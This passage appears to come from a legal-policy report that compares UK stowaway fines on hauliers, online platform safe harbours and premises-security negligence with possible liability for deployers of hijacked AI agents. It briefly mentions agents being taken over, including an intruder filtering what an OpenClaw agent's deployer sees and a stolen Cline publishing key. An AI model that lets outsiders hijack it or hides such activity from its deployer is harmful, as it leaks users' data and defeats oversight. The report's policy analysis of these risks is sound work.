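Many officials believe that tighter port security led migrants to start crossing the Channel in small boats. If so, owners made their lorries more secure, but people still entered Britain. The boats did first appear in numbers after the fences went up, and by 2020 they had replaced lorries as the main route.

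The timing only partly fits this account. The sharpest fall at the ports came in late 2016 and 2017, at least a year before boats began to arrive in significant numbers. The inland figures show that in 2019 more people were still arriving hidden in lorries than by boat. Inspectors also checked whether lorry attempts rose in months when bad weather kept boats ashore. They found some sign of this in 2023 but none in 2022 or 2024, and Bolt concluded that there was no clear and compelling evidence of a direct link.

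People who arrive by boat also differ from those who hide in lorries. About 94% of people who arrive by boat claim asylum, while some of those in lorries want to stay undetected. Many people who jump onto lorries at the roadside can't pay a smuggler for a place in a boat. These differences limit displacement but don't rule it out, because smuggling gangs can adopt a new method and offer it to new customers.

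Comparing the two totals does not give the share displaced, because the boat figures count people who arrived, while the port figures count failed attempts. One person switching to a boat could account for both ten fewer port attempts and one more boat arrival. Bolt recommended research into why people choose particular routes, but the Home Office (2025) declined to commission any, saying that its intelligence assessments already covered displacement.

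Displacement between ports is easier to see, though the evidence is anecdotal. Managers at a security contractor told inspectors that thorough searches at one port had pushed smuggling gangs towards others. Lorry owners at the well-searched port benefit, but the country gains less than that port's figures suggest. The same would be true if fines made deployers secure their agents and exploiters moved on to someone else's.

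The scheme has never had a fair test, because whenever the fines changed, something else that affected stowaways changed too. Its records are consistent with the fines having a useful effect on careless hauliers, but they rule out the fines as the main cause of the early fall.

### Missing data

Better records might have settled the question. Border Force, which runs the checkpoints, aims to screen every freight vehicle but could not give inspectors reliable figures on how many it had searched. Without those figures, a fall in detections could mean fewer stowaways or worse searching. No one knew how many people got through, either. Officials did not know the route taken by 81% of the stowaways detected in Britain.

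The penalty team's database was designed before the reform and could not record a case with no stowaways. To enter a fine for an empty but unsecured lorry, staff had to add one fictitious stowaway. Inspectors selected 120 case files but could examine only 103, because the team had lost some and archived others. They also asked for a list of cases that had missed the 180-day deadline for issuing a penalty. In 23 of them, the recorded date of abandoning the case was earlier than the date of the incident.

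The checks on unsecured lorries were too irregular to measure compliance. At the French ports, only one mobile team could report a lorry for being unsecured, and other officers could only advise the driver. One of the team's managers said it was asked to help with passport checks or casework 90% to 95% of the time. Managers said it was "potluck" whether a driver was checked. Even a small random sample of lorries would have shown whether the share of unsecured vehicles was falling, as the reform intended.

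Bolt recommended that the government publish an annual report on the scheme and its deterrent effect. The Home Office agreed to improve its data but refused to commit to a yearly report because it did not consider this the best use of resources. It expected an assessment of the scheme to emerge from the data.

### Unpaid fines

Between January 2022 and early September 2024, officials imposed penalties that came to £36.5 million after reductions. Drivers and owners had paid £10.1 million of that by the end of the period and still owed £26.4 million, some of it under instalment plans. A senior manager thought that about £18 million of the debt was recoverable.

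The high maximum partly explains the shortfall. A penalty of £48,000 is more than many drivers earn in a year, so officials assess what each driver can afford. One such assessment reduced a driver's penalty from £64,000 to £180. For drivers with little money, the headline amount has almost no relation to what they will pay, which is the judgment-proof problem described earlier. Small companies can get reductions of up to 75%.

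The government has one advantage as a creditor, because the lorries keep coming back. If a penalty remains unpaid, the government can detain the vehicle. *The Detention and Sale of Transporters in Carriers' Liability Civil Penalty Law* (Berry, 2026) explains that it can also sell the vehicle. But because of poor records, officers stopped 415 lorries by mistake from February 2023 to mid-November 2024, and the owners of half of them had already paid in full.

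Delays also weakened the deterrent. Border Force gave drivers no paperwork at the roadside, and some learned months later that they faced a penalty, sometimes after deleting evidence that could have helped them. The team had planned for 75 full-time staff but had about 40 in the first year of the new rules.

### Careful and honest drivers

Under the 2023 code, a driver could get a 50% reduction in the penalty only by complying with every regulation. Hauliers complained that a driver who missed a single item could owe as much as one who had done no checks. One company received a penalty even though it had secured its trailer so well that the stowaway could only lie on top of it. Officials did not explain how the company could have secured the trailer better.

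In another case, security guards at a truck stop in Calais led a migrant away from the lorries but did not take him out through the pedestrian gate. When a lorry paused at the exit, he crawled onto its chassis. Officials reduced the company's £3,000 penalty to nothing because its cameras had recorded this, it had followed all the rules and it was accredited. The driver had also followed the rules but still owed £1,843 after a means test. The Home Office told inspectors that there was "nothing more the driver could have done" but that the penalty was consistent with the scheme's stricter approach to liability.

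A fine in such a case can't improve the driver's precautions. It could in theory discourage trips through Calais, much as strict liability discourages risky activities, but the government did not want less trade. In practice, it made the scheme look arbitrary and gave drivers a reason to fight it. Before the reform, the team received about 30 court appeals a year, and by October 2024 it had 111 under way. Carriers also formally objected to 3,221 of the stowaway penalties imposed between January 2022 and August 2024, and the Home Office reduced 1,424 of those penalties.

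Fining drivers who reported stowaways was more harmful, because it discouraged reporting. In October 2023 the owner of a camper van discovered two people inside during a crossing to Portsmouth and told the ferry company, which alerted Border Force. Although he had complied with the rules, officials only reduced his penalty from £12,000 to £3,000, and said they were keeping some of it for its "educational value". After he appealed, the government cancelled the penalty and paid his legal costs.

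The discounts for reporting were also inconsistent. One driver who had done every check got 25% off for calling the police after reaching Britain, while another who had done no checks got 50% off for doing the same. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2025) records an MP's complaint that a haulier, Alcaline Transport, had to pay £10,000 after reporting a stowaway. The minister, Angela Eagle, answered that the scheme needed rigorous enforcement and that hauliers could appeal.

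Strictness is a poor reason to fine drivers who report stowaways. A driver who finds a stowaway can open the doors, let the person walk away and say nothing. If reporting leads to a bill for thousands of pounds, some drivers will do that, and officials will lose information about how the person got in. Managers of the penalty team agreed that drivers who reported stowaways should not be fined, but said they lacked the staff to write the guidance. A deployer that finds someone has hijacked its agent faces a similar choice, and it can hide the incident even more easily by deleting a log.

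### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Lorries bound for Britain from northern France have to pass through a few ports, where officers and dogs can search them. Agents have no equivalent checkpoint, and most of their permissions can't be seen from outside. Fines for unsecured agents would therefore depend much more on inspections, complaints and deployers' own reports, so punishing deployers who report would be especially harmful.

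A secure lorry is also easier to define than a secure agent. A padlock that worked last year will usually work this year, and a driver can see a cut in the roof. Hijacking rates for agents vary between models and tasks, and a successful attack may leave no visible trace. A checklist like the British one could cover basic precautions such as narrow permissions, updates and switching off unused agents, but a detailed list of approved filters would go out of date too quickly.

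Drivers travel with their lorries, so they can inspect them after each stop. An agent that reads strangers' messages all day has no natural stopping points, and a person who checked it after every message would be doing much of its work. The lorry scheme therefore supports a duty to secure an agent before leaving it unattended more strongly than a duty to keep checking on it.

The harm also differs. A stowaway usually takes nothing from a particular person, so the government can keep the fine without leaving a victim uncompensated. Someone who loses their savings through a hijacked agent needs the money back, and a fine paid to the state doesn't return it. Stowaways may also be refugees or trafficking victims, and securing lorries is partly meant to keep them from suffocating or freezing. People who steal through an agent have no such claim to protection, although the honest strangers an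 overcautious deployer shuts out resemble the passengers airlines wrongly refuse.

Copying the lorry scheme's formula for fines would not make sense either. It multiplies the penalty by the number of stowaways, so one driver can be fined £48,000 over a single unnoticed hole in a roof. A hijacked agent can leak an address book of 10,000 people in seconds. At £10,000 per person, the fine would be £100 million, whether the deployer had been reckless or had missed one setting.

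## Liability of online platforms for what their users do

An online platform can carry material from millions of strangers, far more than its staff could check item by item. Lawmakers have therefore mostly avoided making platforms strictly liable for what users post. Some give platforms near-immunity, some protect them until they ignore a complaint, and some require them to reduce risks before anyone complains.

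### Three designs

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act 1996 comes closest to immunity. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation, the person accused can sue the user but not the platform, even if the platform received a complaint and left the post up. *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) traces the rule about complaints to a 1997 case, *Zeran v. AOL*. The protection doesn't cover copyright or federal crimes, and since 2018 it has had an exception for sex trafficking.

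The immunity can protect a platform that profits from the wrongdoing. *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2023) criticises it using the case of three girls whom traffickers advertised on Backpage, a classified advertising site. The girls alleged that after its rival Craigslist closed a similar escort section in 2010, Backpage deliberately built up its own in ways that made trafficking easier. A federal appeals court dismissed their claim in 2016 because of Section 230.

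Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, gives platforms a safe harbour from liability for their users' copyright infringement, but a platform can lose it. The platform must publish a contact address. When a copyright owner sends a valid notice there, the platform counts as knowing about the material and must remove it "expeditiously". The user can send a counter-notice, which must identify the user and accept a court's authority over the dispute. The platform then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner has gone to court. A platform that ignores a valid notice loses the safe harbour, but the copyright owner still has to prove a claim against it.

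The EU applies a similar rule to illegal content of all kinds. The rule comes from a 2000 directive and is now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, as Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) notes. The directive had no counter-notice procedure, but the Act requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal and requires all but small firms to handle users' complaints.

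The Digital Services Act also places preventive duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess how their services could spread illegal content or cause certain other harms, take proportionate measures and pay for an independent audit. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also covers much smaller services, and the regulator, Ofcom, required them to finish their first assessments of the risk from illegal content by 16 March 2025. Under both laws, regulators can fine a platform for inadequate precautions without proving that a particular post harmed someone, much as British officials can fine the owner of an unsecured lorry even if no stowaway is inside.

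### What counts as knowledge

Safe harbours depend on what a platform knows, and courts disagree about how much that knowledge should matter. In *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism. The family argued that the companies knew the group used their services and had done too little to remove it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and their services were not closely enough connected to the attack.

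The internet provider Cox had much more specific knowledge. A contractor for the music industry sent Cox over 163,000 notices in about two years, each identifying a subscriber's connection, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict on 25 March 2026 because knowing about infringement does not make a provider liable unless it "intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook*, 2026). A copyright owner can show that intention by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

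All nine justices ruled for Cox, but two did not join the majority's reasoning (Crouch, *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, 2026). The decision overturned decades of lower-court rulings that had treated knowledge as sufficient for liability, according to Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). It also makes the DMCA's safe harbour less valuable, because a provider needs less protection from claims that would fail anyway.

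*Taamneh* and *Cox* concerned liability for someone else's wrong, so they do not settle a negligence claim against a deployer, which rests on the deployer's own carelessness and does not require proof of intent. If the same test did apply to exploited agents, victims would almost never win, since hardly any deployer intends a stranger to hijack its agent. The two cases do show that American judges are reluctant to hold that knowing about misuse creates a duty to stop it.

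The EU's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in a case about Russmedia, which runs a Romanian marketplace for classified advertisements. In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement there that falsely claimed a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. One Romanian court awarded her €7,000, and another reversed the award because it considered Russmedia a mere host.

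The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) held that Russmedia, an online marketplace operator, was responsible under data protection law for the personal data in its users' advertisements. Before publishing, a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life, and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. It must also try to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements. The safe harbour for hosts does not exempt it from these duties. The Romanian courts still have to decide the claim against Russmedia. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls the ruling a departure from long-standing case law, while Woods (2025) notes that some commentators doubt how far it extends beyond its facts.

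Cox kept serving customers after 163,000 notices and was not liable, whereas Russmedia acted within an hour and may still have to pay. The two courts applied different laws to different businesses. *Russmedia* also shows the limits of acting on complaints. A quick response could not undo the harm once the photographs had spread, and the same is true when an agent leaks private messages.

### Why some sites disappear faster than others

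The best evidence on how quickly notices work comes from Moore and Clayton, who measured how long several kinds of unlawful website stayed online in 2007 and early 2008. The sites included phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords; fake escrow agents, which pretend to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive; and mule-recruitment sites, which hire people to pass on stolen money.

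| Type of site | Who sought removal | Sites | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, free hosting, company aware | The imitated company | 240 | 4.3 hours | 0 hours |
| Phishing, free hosting, company unaware | Not the company | 155 | 114.7 hours | 29 hours |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 696 | 222 hours | 24.5 hours |
| Mule recruitment | Mainly volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 308 hours | 188 hours |
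| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and national police forces | 2,585 | 719 hours | 288 hours |
| Illegal pharmacies | Apparently almost nobody | 82 | 1,371 hours | 1,405 hours |

A median of zero means that most of the sites had gone before the researchers could check them. Images of child abuse are illegal in far more places than most other content, yet they stayed online for a month on average. Phishing sites disappeared within hours, although no law prescribed a takedown notice for them and courts were almost never involved. Moore and Clayton conclude that the complainant's motivation matters more than the legal framework. Banks were losing money to phishing, so they contacted hosting companies anywhere in the world. The British hotline for abuse images, the Internet Watch Foundation, contacted hosts only in Britain, where it expected removal within 48 hours. It passed foreign cases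 to police or hotlines abroad because it felt that approaching foreign hosts itself would be "treading on other people's toes".

The types of site differ in other ways, so motivation may not explain the whole gap. The researchers did not know how the abuse sites were hosted, and some may have been technically harder to remove. The pharmacies allow a fairer comparison, because criminals hosted them on networks of constantly changing machines that they also used for some phishing sites. Phishing sites on these networks lasted 96 hours on average, and the pharmacies lasted 14 times as long.

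Even banks were selective about which criminal sites they tried to remove. Sites that recruited money mules helped criminals launder money stolen from many banks' customers, but no bank could be sure that it would benefit from removing any particular site, so banks left the job to volunteers. Victims of exploited agents could face the same problem if an attack takes a small amount from each of thousands of people.

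### What happened after FOSTA

In 2018 the US Congress cut back Section 230 with a law known as FOSTA. The law removed immunity from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking and made it a crime to run a site with intent to promote prostitution. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements on 23 March, two days after Congress passed the law. Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April, five days before the president signed it.

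Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, studied 153 American cities to see whether outcomes changed more in those that had relied heavily on the two sites. Seven months after the closures, each advertisement removed had led to 0.73 new ones on other sites. More than three-quarters of the increase was on sites outside US jurisdiction. They found no significant effect on reported trafficking, prostitution arrests, rape or murders of women. Their trafficking figures are weak because they count only cases that reached charities, police or the news.

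Prosecutors rarely used the new crime at first. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found one prosecution under it by March 2021 and no award of damages. Prosecutors had brought at least 11 cases against such sites since 2014, mostly under older racketeering and money-laundering laws. Gretta Goodwin, who led the audit work, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be too early to judge the law after three years.

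Investigations also became harder. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, but requests to foreign countries could take months or years. According to an FBI document cited by GAO, the bureau's ability to find victims and traffickers fell significantly after the seizure.

In *Erased*, Blunt and Wolf (2020) surveyed 98 sex workers online, and 72.5% said they faced more economic instability than before April 2018. Many had lost websites that they used to check whether a client had a history of violence. Shah (2026), in *The illegal market for sex in the United States*, notes that 33.8% of the group reported more violence from clients. Activist networks helped to recruit the respondents, and about a quarter lived outside the United States. There was also no comparison group, so the survey cannot show how much of the change was due to FOSTA. Its results are still compatible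 with Zeng and colleagues' finding on rape, because police figures cover the whole population and omit attacks that victims don't report.

GAO points out that no one can separate the law's effect from that of the Backpage seizure. Prosecutors seized the site under other laws, so the displacement figures show what happens when large sites close, not whether liability makes a site that stays open more careful.

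Backpage's advertisers and customers were looking for each other and could meet again elsewhere, whereas an exploiter who fails against one agent has to find another vulnerable one. Even if 73% of attacks on agents moved to other victims, containment in the earlier invented example would prevent $4,050 of harm for $3,000. A deployer also has less reason than Backpage to move abroad, since it usually gains nothing from the exploitation.

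### The newer duties

There is little evidence yet on the European and British risk duties. The closest study, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), is about sexual deepfakes, which are fake explicit images of real people. It examines two events in spring 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider dropped it.

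The researchers counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each deepfake section with a combination of other pornographic sections on the same site, weighted to match its trend before the events. After the events, one site's deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than its comparison, and another's section for AI-generated images received 103 more. A request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, received 3,294 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. Two other sections showed no significant change.

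On the site with 737 extra posts, the increase began in mid-March, around Ofcom's deadline for risk assessments. The British duties evidently did not stop deepfakes there, but the study cannot isolate their effect. Ofcom had also only just begun to enforce them. The American duty to remove images was not yet in force, because Congress had given platforms a year to prepare.

Users moving from MrDeepfakes probably explain only part of the increase. That site had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Even if all its users had moved to the first site, they would not account for 737 extra posts unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier near the end. Better image generators may also have increased deepfakes everywhere, which the comparison sections would not fully reflect. The study is good evidence that a new law and one closure did not suppress deepfakes, but weak evidence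 that they caused the growth.

### Wrongful removals

Platforms have the same reason to over-block as Yale had when it cut off Napster, since they lose almost nothing by deleting a lawful post. Karaganis and Urban (2015) audited a sample of the 108 million copyright requests sent to Google's search engine over six months in 2013. In the sample, 4.2% of requests targeted the wrong content, which would be about 4.5 million requests overall, and 28.9% had features that raised doubts about the claim, though some of those claims may have been valid. Google complied with 97.5% of all requests, and almost none received a substantive examination.

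Automation made that volume possible, but Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were less accurate on average than automated ones (*28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*). The trouble with automation is that it produces more notices than people can review. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) found in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* that a few large platforms had replaced notices with filters.

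Moore and Clayton describe two older experiments that tested hosts with false complaints. In 2003 Oxford researchers posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is long out of copyright, and complained anonymously that it infringed copyright. A British host removed it. An American host first asked for a declaration under penalty of perjury, which the researchers would not make. In the Netherlands in 2004, seven of ten hosts removed a famous nineteenth-century text, taking between three hours and three days. Nobody contested these removals, so the experiments do not show how many mistakes a counter-notice would have corrected.

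The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) warns that many studies of wrongful removal come from people who particularly want to protect free expression, and that researchers have paid less attention to unlawful material that platforms fail to remove. The evidence shows that wrongful removal happens on a large scale, but not that it does more harm than leaving unlawful material up.

### The case for immunity

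Section 230's defenders can point to these audits, because immunity removes the pressure to delete a lawful post whenever someone who dislikes it complains.

That argument is much weaker for agents. A platform carries other people's speech, whereas an agent acts with its deployer's access. If a deployer stops its agent from paying a new supplier without approval, it silences nobody and bears most of the inconvenience itself. The argument still has some force where agents handle the public's messages, since a nervous deployer might refuse to read any of them.

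Immunity also lets platforms look for wrongdoing without increasing their liability. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them, and Congress passed Section 230 partly to reverse that result. The same problem could arise with agents. If deployers were liable only for attacks they knew about, they could reduce their liability by not reading their logs, and those who had forgotten their agents entirely would be the best protected. A law can avoid this by also holding deployers liable for attacks they should have known about, or by ensuring that good-faith monitoring does not increase their liability.

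Legislators have a further reason for caution when they don't know what a new liability will do. Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform* treats FOSTA as a cautionary tale for that reason. Liability for agents could similarly deter a small business from offering a useful service that it could run fairly safely. But immunity would leave strangers to bear losses that a deployer could prevent cheaply, so uncertainty is a better argument for a narrow duty than for no duty at all.

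### Notices about an agent

A notice usually arrives too late to prevent the first harm. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* reports a median removal time of 33 minutes for phishing sites, though Netcraft sells removal services. Removal at that speed can protect many people, because a phishing site keeps attracting victims. Netcraft's *DMCA vs. Technical Disruption* reports that 95% of visits occur within 20 hours of detection. A hijacked agent, however, can send a payment or leak an address book in seconds, before any notice could arrive.

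The victim may also not know whom to notify. A bank can usually trace the host of a phishing site from the site's address. But someone whose details leaked from a stranger's mailbox may notice only a fraudulent loan months later, and be unable to tell which agent was responsible. Even a victim who receives a message from a hijacked agent may only be able to reply to an account the agent controls. The intruder might then delete the complaint, since O'Reilly showed that someone who takes over an OpenClaw agent can filter what its deployer sees. A contact address that the agent cannot access, like the one the DMCA requires of platforms, would help victims who can identify the deployer.

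Notices are more useful against repeat exploitation. Khan privately told Cline exactly what was wrong weeks before its publishing key was stolen. A rule that made deployers responsible for further harm after a credible warning would have given Cline a stronger reason to act in January. It would need to cover warnings from security researchers as well as complaints from victims, because a warning may come before there are any victims.

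The deployer would also have to fix the weakness, because stopping the current attack may not be enough. Moore and Clayton found that within 24 weeks criminals broke back into about 22% of hacked machines used for phishing, often because the administrator had removed the fake page without repairing the flaw. Over the same length of time, child abuse images reappeared on 41% of the sites that had hosted them. Cline similarly shut down its vulnerable workflow but left the stolen key working.

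A notice to the deployer of an abandoned agent may go unread, but someone else may be able to act. Many phishing pages were on neglected blogs and message boards with outdated software. Pages on hacked machines still disappeared within 3.5 hours on average when the imitated company knew about them, sometimes after a complaint through the machine's internet provider. A hosting company or model supplier could likewise suspend an abandoned agent. This depends on a persistent complainant, and a stranger who has lost $20 is unlikely to be as persistent as a bank.

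False notices are a smaller danger with agents than on platforms. A competitor might falsely report a shop's agent to get it switched off, but the shop can check its own logs and has a strong reason to keep a useful agent running. A host that receives a copyright complaint often lacks the facts to judge it and has little interest in defending the post. Requiring complainants to identify themselves and describe the incident would deter some false reports, though anonymous warnings can be accurate.

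When harm happens in seconds, duties to take precautions are a better model than duties to respond to notices. An annual assessment and audit on the scale that the Digital Services Act requires would be out of proportion for a plumber whose agent books appointments. A narrower approach could follow *Russmedia*, where the court required checks before publication only for advertisements containing sensitive data. A deployer could similarly let its agent answer routine questions on its own but require a person's approval before the agent publishes software or sends out medical records.

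## Liability of property owners for crimes on their premises

American law generally doesn't require people to protect others from criminals, but courts often make an exception for building owners. A landlord, shop or hotel may have to compensate a tenant or customer for a crime that better security would have prevented. The outcome of most of these lawsuits, known as negligent-security claims, depends mainly on how much warning the owner had.

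### Why a landlord must guard against intruders

In October 1959 Sarah Kline moved into a block of about 585 flats at 1500 Massachusetts Avenue in Washington. A doorman stood at the main entrance day and night, an employee watched the lobby, and garage attendants could see who came in by one side door. By mid-1966 the doorman was gone, the lobby desk was often empty, and another side door often stayed unlocked all night. Assaults and robberies in the hallways were increasing, and Kline had urged the landlord to secure the building. In November 1966 an intruder attacked and robbed her outside her own door, two months after a similar attack on another tenant.

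In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Ave. Apartment Corp* (1970), the D.C. Circuit held a landlord liable for an attack on a tenant, mainly because nobody else could have prevented it. A tenant can fit a stronger lock to her own flat, but she can't staff the lobby or guard the garage, and the police do not patrol private hallways. The court wrote that the landlord is "no insurer of his tenants' safety, but he certainly is no bystander". The landlord also knew about earlier crimes in the building.

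The court also reasoned that tenants who keep paying rent can expect the security they had when they moved in, and that innkeepers, whom the judges thought the closest historical parallel to landlords, have long had to protect their guests. The landlord therefore had to maintain the level of protection it had provided in 1959, but could use different means, such as replacing some staff with an intercom and automatic locks.

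The landlord relied on an earlier New Jersey decision, *Goldberg v. Housing Authority of Newark*. The court there reasoned that because anyone can foresee a crime almost anywhere, a duty based on foreseeability would require every shop and factory to have its own police. The *Kline* court replied that this confused the possible with the probable, and that another attack in this building had been almost certain. It accepted that landlords would pass the cost on in higher rents, but said tenants already bore the burden of poor security through thefts, injuries and insurance premiums. New Jersey's highest court later changed course in *Trentacost v. Brussel* (1980), which *Landlord Liability for Crimes Against Tenants* (2007) describes as the landmark case that based the duty on a landlord's implied promise that a home is fit to live in.

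### Four tests of foreseeability

Courts that accept such a duty still disagree about when a crime is foreseeable. The Supreme Court of Louisiana's *Posecai v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (1999) describes four tests:

- **Imminent harm.** The owner has a duty only if it knows that a particular attack is about to happen. Most courts now consider this too narrow.
- **Prior similar incidents.** The victim must point to earlier crimes on or near the property. Courts consider how many there were, how recent they were and how closely they resembled this one.
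- **Totality of the circumstances.** Earlier crimes matter, but so do the location, the state of the property and anything else that bears on the risk. This was the most common test in 1999.
- **Balancing.** The court weighs how foreseeable and how serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it. An expensive precaution requires stronger evidence of danger than a cheap one.

Suppose a robber holds up a customer at gunpoint one evening in a supermarket's car park. Half the lights have been broken for a month, and robberies are common in the surrounding streets. Fixing the lights would have cost $2,000, and a guard $60,000 a year. Nobody had warned the supermarket about this robber. The table gives the likely result if the car park had two muggings in the previous year, and if it had none.

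| Test | Two earlier muggings | No earlier crime in the car park |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent harm | No duty | No duty |
| Prior similar incidents | Probably a duty | Only if the court counts the robberies nearby |
| Totality of the circumstances | A duty | Probably a duty |
| Balancing | A duty to mend the lights, but probably not to hire a guard | Perhaps a duty to mend the lights, but almost certainly not to hire a guard |

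The prior-incidents test is simple to state, but the first victim may recover nothing, however obvious the danger was, and courts differ on how many earlier crimes are enough. The totality test avoids these problems, but it makes almost any business in a high-crime area responsible for security. The Louisiana judges worried about raising the cost of doing business in places that were already poor, so they chose the balancing test.

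Balancing also lets a court consider how burdensome a precaution is when deciding whether a duty exists. That would have helped the victim's family in the English case of the stolen minibus, because removing the key would have been no burden.

*Posecai* shows how demanding the test can still be. In July 1995 a man hiding under Shirley Posecai's car at a Sam's Club store robbed her of jewellery worth nearly $19,000. Her expert counted 83 robberies and other crimes against people at 13 neighbouring businesses over six and a half years. The store had had only three, and one of those, a mugging in 1992, resembled the attack on Posecai. The court concluded that the store owed her neither a guard nor any lesser measure, such as cameras. One judge who agreed with the result noted that the company's own survey had found most crimes against its customers and staff nationally happened in car parks,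 but he did not think this outweighed the store's good record.

### Attractive nuisance

Owners usually owe trespassers very little, but American law makes an exception for children. In *Sioux City & Pacific Railroad Co. v. Stout* (1873), the US Supreme Court upheld an award to a six-year-old boy who had crushed his foot while playing on a railway turntable the company had left unlocked and unguarded. Such cases led to the rule called attractive nuisance. Under the second Restatement of Torts, an owner is liable if it has reason to know that children are likely to trespass near something artificial that could kill or seriously injure them, if they are too young to appreciate the danger, and if the owner fails to take reasonable care. The benefit of keeping the hazard and the burden of removing it must also be small compared with the risk.

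An unsecured agent also draws in people who have no right to use it, and switching off a forgotten one is no harder than locking a railway turntable. But attractive nuisance lets the intruder recover damages, because a small child is not to blame for trespassing. Someone who exploits an agent does so knowingly, and someone else needs the compensation. Lord Goff's example of fireworks in an unlocked shed is closer, since the claim comes from the neighbour whose house burns down. Attractive nuisance mainly supports the narrower point that an owner can't ignore intruders just because they are trespassing.

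### Written standards in Florida and Georgia

All the tests except imminent harm leave owners unsure what a court will require. Florida tried to give apartment owners more certainty with *Multifamily residential property safety and security; presumption against liability* (2023). The statute covers properties with at least five homes. It presumes that an owner is not liable for an outsider's crime if the owner has substantially done three things:

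- installed a list of security measures, including cameras at entrances and exits, lighting from dusk until dawn, a deadbolt of at least one inch on the door of each home, and locks on windows;
- obtained a security assessment within the past three years from the police or an approved specialist, and complied with it;
- trained its employees in crime prevention.

The owner has to prove that it did these things. The presumption is weaker than a full safe harbour because a victim can rebut it, though the statute does not specify what evidence the victim would need.

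A list can also miss the problem in a particular building. Kline's landlord could have installed everything on Florida's list and still left the side door unlocked, unless the assessment had required locking it. Owners keep the protection even after repeated crimes. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 1423* (2026) would have withdrawn it from owners who had received reports of two or more serious crimes, such as robberies, at the property in the previous 24 months. The bill died in committee in March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/HB 1423* (2026) page.

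Georgia instead made it harder for customers to win claims against property owners over crimes on the premises. Its governor signed the change, SB 68, on 21 April 2025 (Coleman, Steinberg and Lilly, 2025). Under the act, a customer must show that the crime was foreseeable and that it was linked to a hazardous condition the owner knew about, which raised the risk above normal (HunterMaclean, *Summary of SB 68 Tort Reform*, 2025).

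The House committee's text of the Georgia General Assembly's *SB 68* (2025) lets a customer prove foreseeability from similar earlier crimes on the property or within 500 yards, but only if the owner actually knew of them. The owner's knowledge that the attacker had done similar things before can also be enough. Otherwise, the owner must have had a "particularized warning" that identified who was about to attack, what they would do, and where and when. An owner who passed such a warning to the police would not be liable on the basis of it.

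In the hypothetical robbery, the supermarket's broken lights could count as a known hazard. The customer would also have to show that the broken lights made the car park substantially more dangerous than the surrounding area, which is hard where robberies are common. Another problem is that requiring actual knowledge rewards owners who avoid finding out about nearby crimes.

The bill also requires juries to assign part of the blame to the criminal. In an earlier case, an unidentified gunman shot James Carmichael in the car park of a CVS store in Atlanta. According to Law360's *How Ga. Hopes To Leash Injury Suits And Litigation Funders*, Carmichael won a $45 million verdict after the jury put 95% of the blame on the store and 5% on him. Under the bill, a court would presume a split unreasonable if it gave the criminal less blame than the owner and other careless parties. The store's share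 would therefore normally be at most half, and Carmichael could not collect the gunman's share because nobody had found the gunman.

Owners may still take precautions when their share of the damages is capped. In the earlier invented example, halving the damages for an agent that its deployer left open would reduce the expected liability from $20,000 a year to $10,000, still far more than the $3,000 cost of containment. The cap would reduce victims' compensation more than it would change that deployer's behaviour.

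### What a hotel must have known about trafficking

Georgia's bill exempted human trafficking claims from these limits. Since 2008, a federal law has also let victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture which that person knew or should have known was engaged in trafficking. Many victims have sued hotels, alleging that staff ignored signs such as rooms paid for in cash and a stream of male visitors.

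Courts disagree about how closely a hotel must be involved in trafficking to be liable for it. In *Doe #1 v. Red Roof Inns* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected claims against hotel franchisors, the companies that license a brand to local operators. The victims alleged that the franchisors had earned royalties from the rooms, inspected the hotels and seen online reviews that mentioned prostitution. The court held that noticing possible trafficking does not amount to taking part in it, and that the franchisors must also have known, or had reason to know, that the venture was trafficking the women who sued. A trial court in Ohio had required less in *M.A. v. Wyndham Hotels* (2019), letting a claim proceed because the hotels had allegedly rented rooms to people they should have known were traffickers.

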